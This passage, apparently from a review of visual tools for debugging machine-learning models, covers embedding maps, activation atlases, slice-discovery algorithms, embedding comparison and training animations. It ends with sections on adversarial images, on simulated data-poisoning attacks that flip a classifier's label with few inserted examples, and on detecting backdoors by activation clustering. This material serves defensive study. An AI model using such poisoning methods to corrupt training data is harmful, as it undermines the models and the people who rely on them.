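*Embedding Atlas*, by Ren and colleagues, adds automatic clusters and links the map to charts of other information about the data. In their example, a map of 196,630 wine reviews appears beside charts of country, price and score. Selecting three countries and a range of scores in the charts highlights the matching reviews on the map. A developer could add a column that records whether the model was wrong, select the errors, and see whether they are unusually common at night or in one country. This comparison is less affected by the map's distortions because the charts count the inputs directly.

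On an Apple M1 Pro laptop, *Embedding Atlas* drew up to four million points at 60 frames per second, which looks smooth, and more than ten million at 25. These rates measure how fast it draws the map once the embeddings and projection are ready, whereas the 55 seconds for *WizMap* is the time taken to prepare labels, so the figures don't show which tool is faster. *Embedding Atlas* finds clusters from the density of points on the two-dimensional map, using an algorithm from *A Scalable Approach to Clustering Embedding Projections* (2025), so any false neighbours on the map also end up in the clusters. VISLIX reduces this risk by clustering in ten dimensions.

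Ren and colleagues launched the tool in August 2025 and again in March 2026. Newer systems are often more specialised. *InfoCIR* (2026) argues that most embedding tools treat each point in isolation, whatever the model's task, and uses a UMAP map to diagnose image retrieval specifically. *Chronotome* (2025) follows clusters over time and can label them with a language model. *LangLasso* (2026) also uses a language model to describe clusters. The speed of *WizMap* and *Embedding Atlas* is well documented, but it is not well documented whether they help developers find real errors. Neither tool's paper includes a user study, and the scenarios in the *WizMap* paper are hypothetical.

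### Maps of what a layer detects

All these maps show inputs, so the user has to guess which features the model detected in them. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) replaced the inputs with synthetic pictures of the model's activations in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran one million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's activations at a single random position in each photograph. They used UMAP to project the resulting million lists, each of up to several hundred numbers, onto a map. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture for each cell that would produce roughly that average.

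The result is a sheet of small pictures, with animal heads in one area, water in another and lettering in a third. Each cell is labeled with the class it most supports, which Carter and colleagues estimated from activations and gradients, much as AEVis does. Atlases of successive layers progress, as expected, from textures to parts, such as eyes and leaves, and then to something close to the final classes.

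Averaging can create activations that the network never computes. If one photograph produces the activations (4, 0) and another produces (0, 4), and UMAP places them in the same cell, the atlas will draw their average, (2, 2), which neither photograph produced. Clustering the activations in their original space would have reduced this risk. Carter and colleagues tried it but preferred the grid, partly because its pictures looked better.

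The best evidence for the atlas comes from predictions that the researchers tested by editing photographs. To compare two similar classes, they arranged the activations by which of the two each one supports. Among those that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale", one picture resembled a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but the class it supported most was "baseball". They therefore predicted that adding a baseball would make the network more likely to label a whale as a shark. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

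Two other comparisons worked similarly. A round, metallic pattern that supported "scuba diver" was most strongly associated with "steam locomotive", apparently because the network used the same features for locomotives and air tanks. Noodles shifted the classification from "frying pan" towards "wok", though less effectively.

Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each prediction on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the predicted one in about two in five images, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check whether it worked only by covering part of the whale.

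The experiment confirms that baseballs push the network towards "great white shark". Carter and colleagues would also have to paste in a plain white ball to confirm that the red stitching is responsible. They note that many comparisons do not reveal a usable patch, and they tested only one network. They don't say how many predictions failed, so the atlas's success rate is unknown.

### Searching for the errors automatically

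*Slice discovery* algorithms search the embeddings for groups of errors, so the developer doesn't have to look for them on a map. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, describe one of the simplest. It places a ball, the spotlight, in the space of the model's last hidden layer and moves it to where the model does worst. If the centre is μ, an input with embedding xᵢ receives the weight

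kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0).

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge, and a larger τ makes the ball smaller. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average of the losses ℓᵢ,

Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S.

For example, if four inputs have losses of 3, 2, 1 and 5, lie at squared distances of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 from the centre, and τ = 1, their weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. The weighted average loss is (3 + 1.5 + 0.5)/2.25, or about 2.2. The fourth input has the highest loss but doesn't affect the average because it lies on the edge of the ball. Without the minimum total weight S, the ball would shrink until it contained only the input with the highest loss. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the dataset.

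The algorithm starts with a ball that covers all the data and gradually shrinks it. This took less than a minute on one graphics processor. To find a second group, the algorithm reduces the losses of the inputs in the first group and starts again.

On a classifier that predicts gender from face photographs, separate spotlights highlighted faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow, Black faces in poor light and Asian faces. On a model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative, the first spotlight highlighted reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative, probably because it was trained only on English sentences. Listing the reviews with the highest losses would have been less useful, since nearly all of them had the wrong label. The results on chest X-rays and a question-answering dataset were more ambiguous, and d'Eon and colleagues mostly judged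 the groups by looking at them.

Domino, the algorithm of Eyuboglu and colleagues, adds the type of error to the search. It assumes that every input belongs to one of several slices, and scores how well an input fits a slice by

P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ.

The first two factors are the same as in an ordinary clustering method, which groups inputs with similar embeddings. The other two favour slices whose members have the same true label and the same prediction, and γ controls how strongly they do so.

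Suppose a classifier has learned to associate birds with sky and wrongly predicts "bird" for a photograph of an empty sky. Two slices fit the photograph's embedding and true label equally well, but the model predicts "bird" for 10% of one slice and 80% of the other. With γ = 1, the photograph fits the second slice eight times as well as the first, and with γ = 2, 64 times as well. With γ = 0, the prediction has no effect, so the two slices fit equally well and the errors may stay mixed with correct predictions.

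Domino also names its slices, using embeddings from models such as CLIP, which place images and text in the same space. The algorithm averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average of the slice's most common class, and looks for the phrase that best matches the difference. The subtraction stops Domino from describing a slice of birds only as "birds".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they built, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known slice on which the model performs badly. They created these slices by making a subgroup rare, by making a feature occur together with a class, or by adding wrong labels to a subgroup. Their main score, *precision-at-10*, is the share of a discovered slice's ten highest-ranked inputs that belong to the known slice. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images,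 the phrase it ranked first out of thousands was the slice's correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

The score counts only the best match among all the slices an algorithm returns, so even random guessing scores above zero. If a known slice makes up 10% of the data and an algorithm returns 20 random groups, the best group will have about three members of that slice in its top ten, for a score of 0.3. The test cases also have known answers that can be named in a few words, which may not be true of a real model's errors.

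### Do the slices lead people to correct hypotheses?

Developers need to draw a correct conclusion about the model from a group of pictures. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people could do this, using 15 computer science students who had some experience of machine learning. The model detected objects in everyday photographs. Each participant saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and wrote down, for each group, the kind of image on which they thought the model did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and the rest were random selections of the model's errors.

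The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than the model's accuracy on the object in general. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
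| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The matching photographs seem to have come from the same collection that the algorithms had searched. Unless the researchers left out the slices' own images, errors that prompted a hypothesis could also have helped confirm it. The researchers also used CLIP to find candidate photographs before checking them by hand. This may have favoured Domino, which forms its slices in CLIP's embedding space. Domino's advantage over random errors is large enough that it is probably real, but 73% may be too high.

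The most useful result is that a slice's *coherence*, or how well its pictures fit a single description, was almost unrelated to whether a participant's hypothesis was correct. The number of pictures that fitted the participant's description had a correlation of less than 0.1 with correctness. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all the slices from the two algorithms. Researchers had often treated coherence as a sign of a good slice.

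Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the errors within a group and leave out its successes. Suppose the model fails on 10% of all photographs, and also on 10% of the 200 that show snow. An algorithm that collects the 20 snowy errors produces a coherent slice with an error rate of 100%, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model fails more often in snow. Inspecting the slice more closely can't reveal this, because the slice omits the 180 snowy photographs that the model got right.

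Participants also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants examined each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms. For one slice, they all wrote that the model missed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. Several participants asked to see more than the 20 images provided, and one wanted to retrieve more that matched a hypothesis to test it.

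### Naming slices with language models

Later systems use language models to name the groups, and sometimes to find them. In VISLIX, LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describes each error and its surroundings. GPT-3.5 generates follow-up questions and then summarises the answers for the whole cluster. The engineers liked many of the explanations, but two engineers found some superficial, and others were wrong. According to one summary, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Most of the explanations for individual images correctly described the detector as finding only part of the dog, and mentioned towels and pillows as surroundings. GPT-3.5 apparently combined these two details. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but even fluent explanations still need to be tested in the same way as a person's guesses.

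In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) label images with named attributes before grouping them. They argue that methods which cluster first and name afterwards often produce incoherent groups, and cite automatic names such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". A GPT model first proposes attributes that might cause errors, partly by comparing pairs of images. It then tags every image with a value for each attribute, such as "standing" for an animal's pose. The software searches for combinations of tags on which the model being debugged does badly, so every group has a meaningful name from the start.

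The search drops any slice with fewer than ten images and any on which the model does better than on a broader slice that contains it. This removes many useless combinations, but many of the remaining slices could still have high error rates by chance. With 20 attributes of five tags each, there are 4,750 possible pairs of tags and 142,500 possible triples. If errors occur at random at a rate of 5%, a slice of ten images has an 8.6% chance of containing two or more. Out of 1,000 such slices, about 86 would therefore have an error rate of at least 20% by chance alone.

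Chen and colleagues report about 500 error slices for CLIP, some of which may be of this kind. They also predicted slices that did not occur in their validation data and then tested classifiers on them, which is the right sort of test. The largest drop in performance was 64.6%.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) retested several of these algorithms on four image datasets with known weak spots. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear in front of water, and classifiers tend to fail on those shown on land. The comparison included GEORGE, which clusters a classifier's embeddings separately for each class, and K-means, a standard clustering method that ignores errors. The table gives the algorithms' precision-at-10 for ordinary classifiers.

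| Algorithm | Waterbirds | Faces (CelebA) | Cats and dogs (MetaShift) | Sums of two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| K-means | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Spotlight's low scores suggest that high loss alone is a poor guide to any particular weak spot. Its groups may still be meaningful, because a group of errors that the benchmark doesn't list counts as a failure. A second measure is more worrying for Domino. On Waterbirds, about half of the top ten images belonged to the known group, but only 5% of the whole slice did, so a developer who looks at just the top images would get a very misleading idea of the rest.

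Konforti and colleagues' own method scored between 0.78 and 1.00. It works only on models that first predict a list of named concepts, such as a bird's size and the background, and then predict the class from those. Because the names come from the model's own intermediate predictions, they are closer to the cause of an error than a description by an outside model. In one group of land birds misclassified as water birds, the model's main mistake was predicting "medium size", a property of few land birds in the dataset. The background could not fully explain the error, since the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds photographed on water. By contrast, for a group of misclassified women's faces, Domino's naming method suggested "man" and another outside method suggested "native".

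The high scores depend on a good list of concepts, though, and these lists already included the properties that defined most of the known weak spots, such as the background in Waterbirds. A developer who doesn't yet know the problem may leave the right concept off the list. *GH-ESD* (2025) doesn't require a fixed list. It uses a language model to propose possible causes of failure and a vision-language model to look for them in specific regions of the images.

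A person can also help find a slice without labelling every example. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments, where a slice might be comments about one demographic group. Their software selects the examples it is least sure about and asks a person whether they belong to the slice. For several slices, this gave competitive accuracy with only 2% to 10% of the labels. People had already defined these slices, so the experiment measured how much labelling a developer needs to find the members of a known slice.

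## Comparing embeddings across models, training stages and attacked inputs

A developer who retrains a model to fix one group of errors needs to know what else has changed. One way to find out is to compare the model's embeddings of the same inputs before and after retraining. Similar comparisons can show how two separately trained models differ, how a model develops during training, or what an attack does to its inputs. Comparing models this way is difficult because two models can represent the inputs in the same way even when the numbers in their embeddings are completely different.

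### Why the coordinates don't match

Training usually starts from random weights, so chance partly determines which neuron detects which pattern. Neuron 12 might respond to wheels in one model and neuron 300 in another, although both models work equally well.

The axes can also rotate. Suppose a model gives a word the embedding (3, 1), and its next layer multiplies these numbers by the weights (2, 1) and adds the results, for a score of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. In a second model, all the embeddings and weights are rotated a quarter turn, so the word is at (−1, 3) and the weights are (−1, 2). The score is still (−1) × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 7. The word's two positions are about 4.5 apart, but the models compute the same thing. The distances between words are also unchanged, because all the words rotate together.

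Projection adds further arbitrary differences because t-SNE and UMAP involve random choices. Two runs on identical embeddings may place the same cluster on opposite sides of the map. When a dot moves between two maps, the cause could be a difference in the model, its axes or the projection.

### Aligning the spaces or comparing neighbours

One remedy is to rotate one space until it matches the other as closely as possible. *Procrustes alignment* looks for the rotation R that minimises

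Σᵢ ‖R xᵢ − yᵢ‖²,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two positions of input i. Many versions also shift and rescale the points. In the quarter-turn example, the alignment would be perfect.

If only some of the points have moved, however, the alignment spreads their movement over the others. Suppose ten points lie on a line, and one moves 10 units to the right while the others stay still. To minimize the sum of squared differences, the alignment shifts all ten new positions 1 unit to the left. Nine points then seem to have moved left by 1, and the tenth seems to have moved right by only 9. If the two spaces have different structures, no rotation will match them well.

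For *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019) asked 13 people who work with embeddings how they compare them. One had used Procrustes alignment but was reluctant to use it again because it was hard to tell whether the results came from the embeddings or the method. Several distrusted t-SNE for similar reasons.

The other remedy is to ignore the coordinates and compare each point's nearest neighbours. If A is the set of a point's neighbours in one space and B the set in the other, their *Jaccard overlap* is

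J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of neighbours in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of "bank" are "money", "loan", "credit", "river" and "shore" in one model, and "money", "loan", "teller", "vault" and "branch" in another. Two words are in both sets and there are eight different words in total, so the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. This is lower than the share of neighbours that stayed the same, 2/5, because the union includes both the lost and the gained neighbours.

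Rotating either space doesn't change the overlap, and the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions. But the overlap can be low for trivial reasons, for example if many points are almost equally close and tiny changes decide which count as neighbours. It can also be high despite a large change. In the two cell datasets that Bergam and colleagues compared, every point had its neighbours in the same order in both, so the overlap would be 1, although the clusters were much weaker in one dataset.

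An overlap score needs a baseline. If two copies of a model trained from different random starts typically have an overlap of 0.5, the same score between two different models is no evidence of a meaningful difference.

### Sorting words by how much their neighbours changed

Boggust and colleagues interviewed 13 people, 11 of whom examined the neighbours of individual objects, but many worried that they had no principled way to choose which objects to examine. *Embedding Comparator* solves this by calculating the overlap for every object, using 50 neighbours by default, and listing the objects with the least overlap in one column and those with the most in another.

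Each object has a panel, called a *domino*, with two small scatterplots of its neighbours, one per model. Colours distinguish neighbours that the models share from those found in only one, and the neighbours' names are listed above and below the plots. The user can select a region of either model's PCA map, or a range of overlap scores on a histogram, to see only the matching dominoes.

In one case study, a researcher took general-purpose word embeddings and fine-tuned them while training a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Fine-tuning changed the neighbours of "bore" from words like "carrying" to words like "boring" and "dull". It also moved the number 7 closer to positive adjectives, probably because reviewers use 7 as a rating.

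The researcher had not expected "generous" to become more negative. A search of the training reviews found some that called a two-star score generous. This is a good explanation because it comes from the data the model learned from, whereas the word's neighbours show only that it moved. Removing such reviews and retraining the model would test this explanation.

Boggust and colleagues also asked 15 people to compare word embeddings from books of 1800–1810 with those from books of 1990–2000. Each person used both the tool and a programming notebook that already contained code for drawing maps and listing neighbours. On average, they reported their first insight after 1 minute 16 seconds with the tool and 8 minutes 13 seconds with the notebook, and had 10.7 insights with the tool and 4.1 with the notebook. Comparing each person with themselves makes these differences more convincing. But an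 "insight" was any meaningful similarity or difference a participant pointed out, so these results measure how quickly people notice things, not how often they are right. Changes in English are also easier to recognise than changes in an unfamiliar model.

### Emblaze: following groups through several spaces

A list of individual words can miss a whole group that moves together. If 200 animal names stay close to one another but move from the neighbourhood of foods to that of vehicles, most will keep nearly all their nearest neighbours. *Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022) looks for such groups and can compare more than two spaces.

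Emblaze starts with a two-dimensional map of each embedding space, which the user can draw with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. AlignedUMAP, a variant of UMAP, draws all the maps together and penalises differences in a point's position between maps. This reduces random movement but may hide some real movement. Emblaze then applies Procrustes alignment to the maps.

When the user switches to another space, the dots glide to their new positions, and a slider lets the user stop or reverse the animation. It is difficult to follow thousands of moving dots, so Emblaze draws a line, or *Star Trail*, from each dot's old position to its new one. The line is wider and more opaque if more of the point's neighbours have changed. Its strength is

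1 − |A ∩ B| / k,

where k is the number of neighbours, 100 by default. For "bank", with k = 5, the strength would be 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

Emblaze finds these neighbours in the original embeddings, so the trails help distinguish changes in the model from effects of the projection. A long, faint trail means the dot has moved across the map but kept most of its neighbours. The projection may have caused the move, or the point's whole group may have moved. A short, bold trail means the neighbours have changed even though the dot has hardly moved.

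The user can select a group, hide everything but the group and its surroundings, and align the maps on that group alone. In the ten-point example, aligning on the nine stationary points would show the tenth moving the full 10 units. A side panel lists the neighbours that the group most often gained or lost.

To suggest groups, Emblaze compares the changes in points' neighbours. For two points x and y, it calculates

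d(x, y) = ½ [D(gained by x, gained by y) + D(lost by x, lost by y)],

where D is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap. Suppose "flute" gains the neighbours "oboe", "harp" and "drum", while "piccolo" gains "oboe", "harp" and "bagpipe". Two of the four different words are in both sets, so D is 0.5. If the two words also lost exactly the same neighbours, d is (0.5 + 0)/2, or 0.25. Emblaze clusters points that are close by this measure and ranks the clusters, giving preference to those relevant to what the user is looking at. The animal names could form such a cluster because they would lose similar foods and gain similar vehicles, even if each name lost and gained only a few.

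Three researchers tried Emblaze on their own data for two to two and a half hours each. One was comparing BERT, a language model, with versions fine-tuned on a network of common-sense facts. In the original model, the neighbours of colour words included phrases such as "blue umbrella" and "yellow ribbon", which contain colour words but don't name colours. Emblaze also suggested a group of 17 musical instruments. After fine-tuning, less common instruments such as the bagpipe and piccolo joined this group.

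The researcher concluded that the original model relied too much on shared words, but this had been the hypothesis from the start, and a few well-chosen clusters can only illustrate it. A simple test would be to count how many neighbours share a word with each of the 5,000 entities in the sample, before and after fine-tuning.

Another researcher used Emblaze to check the projection of a single model's embeddings. The researcher projected the embeddings of 1,500 small sections of mammograms five times, with different random starts. A long trail drew attention to an image that was labelled as a lesion but lay among normal tissue in four of the five maps. The researcher concluded that the label was probably wrong and the model right. Several projections can be useful because someone with only the fifth map would have missed this image, but a medical expert would need to confirm the diagnosis.

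All three researchers found the suggested groups very useful, though they were initially confused by the coloured stripes that summarise how a group varies across the spaces. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the sessions were not a full evaluation, since the participants had not used any similar tools to compare Emblaze with.

### Choosing among many word-embedding models

Even animated maps become impractical with dozens of models. *LAMVI-2* (Rong, Luckson and Adar, 2018) instead uses a heatmap with one row per model and one column per word. The colour of each cell shows how close that word is to a word the user has chosen. In one example, all seven models placed "valid" near "legitimate", but only two placed "moderate" near it. The heatmap is linked to the models' training settings and test scores, so the user can check whether models that disagree share a setting. One participant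 noticed the whole heatmap change after raising a setting, realised something had gone wrong, and reversed the change.

Rong and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to choose a good model for classifying film reviews. Some used LAMVI-2 and others used command-line tools. The models they chose averaged 0.517 with LAMVI-2 and 0.497 with command-line tools, on a score that combined the classification with distinguishing synonyms from antonyms. Random choices averaged 0.452. With so few participants, the difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance, so the study is weak evidence that LAMVI-2 leads to better choices.

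### Watching a classifier learn

The framework of Wu and colleagues treats training as one of the processes through which a visualization can follow a model. Stages of one training run are easier to compare than separate models because each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so the axes change only gradually. The projection can still move dots without a meaningful change in the embeddings.

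*DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) draws a map after each *epoch*, one complete pass through the training data, and plays the maps as an animation. The background colour shows which class the model predicts in each region. To produce it, the tool trains an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks: one turns an embedding into a position on the map, and the other turns a position back into an embedding. The tool converts every position into an embedding, passes it to the classifier's final layer, and colours the position by the predicted class. It leaves the position white if the two highest class scores, after rescaling to between 0 and 1, differ by no more than 0.1.

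To position these white boundaries well, the tool creates images on which the classifier is undecided. It blends two images that the classifier puts in different classes, adjusting the proportions until the two classes score almost equally. The autoencoder then learns to preserve each image's neighbours among these blends as well as among ordinary images. To keep the animation smooth, the autoencoder starts each epoch with the previous epoch's weights, and a penalty discourages changes to them when most images have kept their neighbours.

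Yang and colleagues tested the maps on ResNet18 classifiers for three image datasets. They measured the average share of an image's 15 nearest neighbours that were also among its 15 nearest on the map. On training images, t-SNE did best by a wide margin, while DeepVisualInsight was about as good as UMAP and better than PCA. DeepVisualInsight preserved neighbours best among the boundary examples, so it is a better choice than t-SNE for studying boundaries, but not for finding similar training images.

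They also checked whether dots moved less when images kept more of their neighbours, which would ideally give a strong negative correlation. On test images from CIFAR10, the correlation was −0.498, compared with −0.448 for a version of UMAP that also started from the previous epoch's map. Changes in neighbours therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how far the dots moved (0.498² ≈ 0.25).

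Another limitation of the coloured regions is that two embeddings with different predicted labels can land on the same spot, which can have only one colour. That colour shows the classifier's prediction for the embedding that the autoencoder reconstructs from the spot's position, so users should check an image's actual prediction before concluding that the model misclassified it.

### What the animations revealed, and what they invented

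In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR10 training images wrong labels. Correctly labelled images moved into the region of their class within the first few epochs. The mislabelled ones stayed in the region of their original class for much longer, and some moved to the region of the wrong label only late in training, as the model memorised them. A developer could use this delay to find labelling errors, although correctly labelled images that are hard to classify may also move late. Counting how many epochs the model takes to predict each image's label would be a simpler way to find both kinds of image.

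The tool also illustrated a side effect of adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. Over three stages, accuracy on attacked images rose from 51.3% to 68.8%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.3% to 89.9%. The animation showed ten attacked images moving into the region of their correct class and pulling a nearby test image of another class in with them. This plausibly explains how the model improves on attacked images while getting worse on ordinary ones, but the researchers picked the test image as an example, and only the accuracy figures show how common such losses were.

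Some of the movement in these animations was false. Later in 2022, *Temporality Spatialization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues) examined DeepVisualInsight's maps of epochs 97 to 100 of a training run, when the classifier had almost stopped changing. One dot moved back and forth although its image's embedding and neighbours stayed the same. A new "bird" region also appeared next to the "cat" region, although the bird images there had come no closer to cats in the embedding space. A developer could easily have mistaken either error for unstable training. The opposite error also occurred, when a dot stayed still while its image's embedding changed a lot. The paper attributes this to the smoothness penalty, which depends on the average image and can therefore hold back the dots of the few images whose embeddings are really changing.

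Their replacement, TimeVis, trains a single autoencoder on all the epochs. It links each embedding to its neighbours in the same epoch and to embeddings of the same image in nearby epochs, so an image that hardly changes should stay in nearly the same place. The researchers report that TimeVis shows movement more faithfully, performs comparably on the other measures, and is 15 times as fast as DeepVisualInsight, which needed about 15 minutes per epoch, or roughly a day for 100 epochs. Zhou's *NeuroMapper* uses aligned UMAP to address the same problem of random differences between maps.

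Even an accurate animation contains too many dots for a person to watch. *DeepDebugger* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) therefore automatically recommends images that move abnormally during training, and its recommendations improve as the user accepts or rejects them. In a study with 16 participants and two debugging tasks, the recommendations either reduced the time taken by 18.1% or improved performance by 20.3%.

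### Attacked images among their false classmates

Comparing clean and attacked images is simpler in one respect, because both go through the same model. Their embeddings have the same axes, so an analyst can subtract one from the other without aligning them first.

Besides ranking neurons, the system of Li and colleagues displays one t-SNE map of clean images and another of their attacked versions. The embeddings come from the penultimate layer, just before the layer that computes the class scores. On the map of the 8,200 attacked CIFAR10 images, images with the same false label tended to form large clusters, which contained smaller clusters of images with the same true label. The maps of Places365 scenes looked similar. For example, the attacked images labelled "martial arts gym" mainly showed boxing rings and indoor basketball courts.

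The large clusters are not surprising. If the model labels an attacked cat "dog", the image's embedding must produce a higher score for "dog" than for "cat". Most of the attacked cats that Li and colleagues displayed had a "dog" probability close to 100%, so their embeddings had moved well past the boundary between the two classes.

The smaller clusters are more informative because they suggest that the layer still separates images by their true class. Suppose an embedding has three numbers: a "cat" score, a "dog" score, and a third number that the final layer ignores. An attack moves a cat image from (6, 1, 2) to (1, 6, 2) and a horse image from (1, 1, −2) to (1, 6, −2). The model now gives both images the same scores and labels them "dog", but their embeddings are still 4 apart. On a map, they could appear in separate groups within one "dog" cluster.

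Li and colleagues interpret the small clusters as a sign that each true class has its own pattern of attack. In the example, however, the third number was there before the attack, and the clusters are what remains of the original images. These explanations can't be distinguished from the map alone, but subtracting each clean embedding from its attacked version would help. If the differences also cluster by true class among images with the same false label, the attack probably changes each class in its own way. A probe that predicts the true class from the attacked embeddings would also measure how much information about that class survives, without relying on t-SNE's clusters.

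The analyst also can't tell how the attack moved an image by comparing the two maps. Unless t-SNE was run on the clean and attacked images together, a dot's position on one map has no relation to its position on the other. A better measure would be the share of dogs among an attacked cat's nearest clean images in the original embedding space. A high share means the attack has made the cat's embedding resemble those of real dogs, while a low share means the attacked image may be in a region that the model labels "dog" but that contains few real dogs.

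None of these comparisons would show how the attack worked, because they all use embeddings from near the end of the network. An attack might weaken the detection of a cat's ears, strengthen the detection of a dog's nose, or act through features unrelated to either animal, and the image would still appear in the "dog" cluster. Repeating the neighbour comparison at every layer would show where an attacked image first leaves its original neighbourhood. The analyst could then restore the clean activations at that layer, which is the same test that would show whether the panda's missing ear mattered.

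## Finding poisoned training data and backdoors

An analyst who compares clean and attacked images knows which ones the attacker changed. Poisoned training examples are harder to study because they are mixed in with thousands of ordinary ones, and only the attacker knows a backdoor's trigger. A defender can estimate how vulnerable a dataset is before anyone attacks it, or search it for poisoned examples that may already be there.

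### How many insertions would it take?

*Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that simulates poisoning attacks on a two-class classifier. The simulated attacker knows everything about the model and can add training examples but can't change existing ones. The system then lists every training example with two measures of its vulnerability.

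One measure is the example's distance to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. The system moves away from the example in several random directions, in small steps, and counts the steps until the answer changes. The smallest count gives the estimate. With steps of 0.1 and changes after 8, 5 and 12 steps, the estimate is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. It tends to be too high, because a random direction is rarely the shortest way to the boundary. For a linear classifier with 784 inputs, a typical random direction gives a distance about 28 times the true one (√784 = 28). The estimates are therefore more useful for ranking examples than as distances.

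The other measure is the number of insertions needed to flip the example's label. The simulated attacker adds examples of the opposite class that lie close to the target, such as slightly altered copies of real ones, and the system retrains the model until its prediction for the target changes. The poisoning rate is the number of insertions divided by the size of the dataset. A rate below 5% counts as high risk, 5% to 20% as intermediate, and above 20% as low, because an attacker who has to insert that many examples would probably be caught.

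Once the analyst selects a target, the system shows the poisoned dataset on a t-SNE map and draws a graph of the target's nearest neighbours. The graph also shows how much each neighbour influences the target. To measure this, the system retrains the model without the neighbour and computes

influence = |p(without the neighbour) − p(with it)|,

where p is the probability that the model gives to a class for the target. If the probability of "six" is 0.55 with an inserted example and 0.35 without it, the influence of that example is 0.20.

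### An eight that became a six

Ma and colleagues first tried the system on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, which they trained on 200 handwritten sixes and 200 eights. They chose the example that needed the most poisoned insertions to flip under one of the system's two attacks. It was an eight, and flipping it took only 14 insertions, a poisoning rate of 3.5%. No other example needed more, so all 400 were at high risk from this attack.

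The model's overall scores hardly changed, and no other example changed class. One changed answer among 400 moves accuracy by only 0.25 percentage points, so a developer who monitors accuracy would miss such an attack. The neighbour graph showed the insertions linking the eight to two sixes. An expert on the team suggested that the data were too sparse, with few real examples to keep the boundary in place, and proposed adding verified examples or reducing the number of features.

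In the second case, the attacker wanted to worsen a spam filter's overall performance. Ma and colleagues trained the filter on 243 ordinary emails and 157 spam emails. The most harmful target required 51 insertions, equal to 12.75% of the training set, and reduced the number of spam emails caught from 141 to 127, lowering recall from 0.90 to 0.81. Many of the emails whose classification changed had been close to the decision boundary. Another target lowered recall by 0.07 with only 29 insertions, which is about a third more damage per insertion. An analyst who looked only for the worst outcome would have overlooked this more efficient attack. The caught and missed spam emails add up to the 157 in the training set, so the case doesn't show how much new spam would get through.

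Four experts in adversarial machine learning, one of them a collaborator on the project, discussed the system in a group interview of about 90 minutes. They liked being able to see the risk for individual examples and trace which insertions had flipped a label. One also thought the influence display could help attackers use fewer insertions by revealing unnecessary ones. The researchers had to keep re-explaining the views during the first hour. The experts found the system plausible and useful, but nobody used it to protect a model.

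### Why retraining doesn't scale

Both cases involve small datasets and models that train almost instantly. Even so, computing the insertion counts for 400 examples took about 15 minutes. At that speed, 50,000 examples would take about 31 hours, but a deep network takes far longer to train than logistic regression. If one training run took an hour, retraining without each of 50,000 images in turn to measure its influence would take 50,000 hours, or almost six years. Ma and colleagues suggest analysing only a sample, which reduces the number of runs but not the time each one takes.

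Leaving out one example at a time can also miss examples that work together. Suppose an attacker inserts two identical emails, and either one is enough to flip the target. Removing one changes nothing because the other still flips the target, so each has an influence of about zero. To find the cause, the defender would have to remove both at once, and there are far too many possible groups of examples to try them all.

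### Two reasons for the same label

Defenders of deep networks usually train once and then look for groups of suspicious examples in the network's activations. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) observe that a backdoored network gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. It labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of how the sign looks, but it gives a poisoned stop sign that label only because of a sticker, even though the sign still looks like a stop sign. This difference should be visible in the activations.

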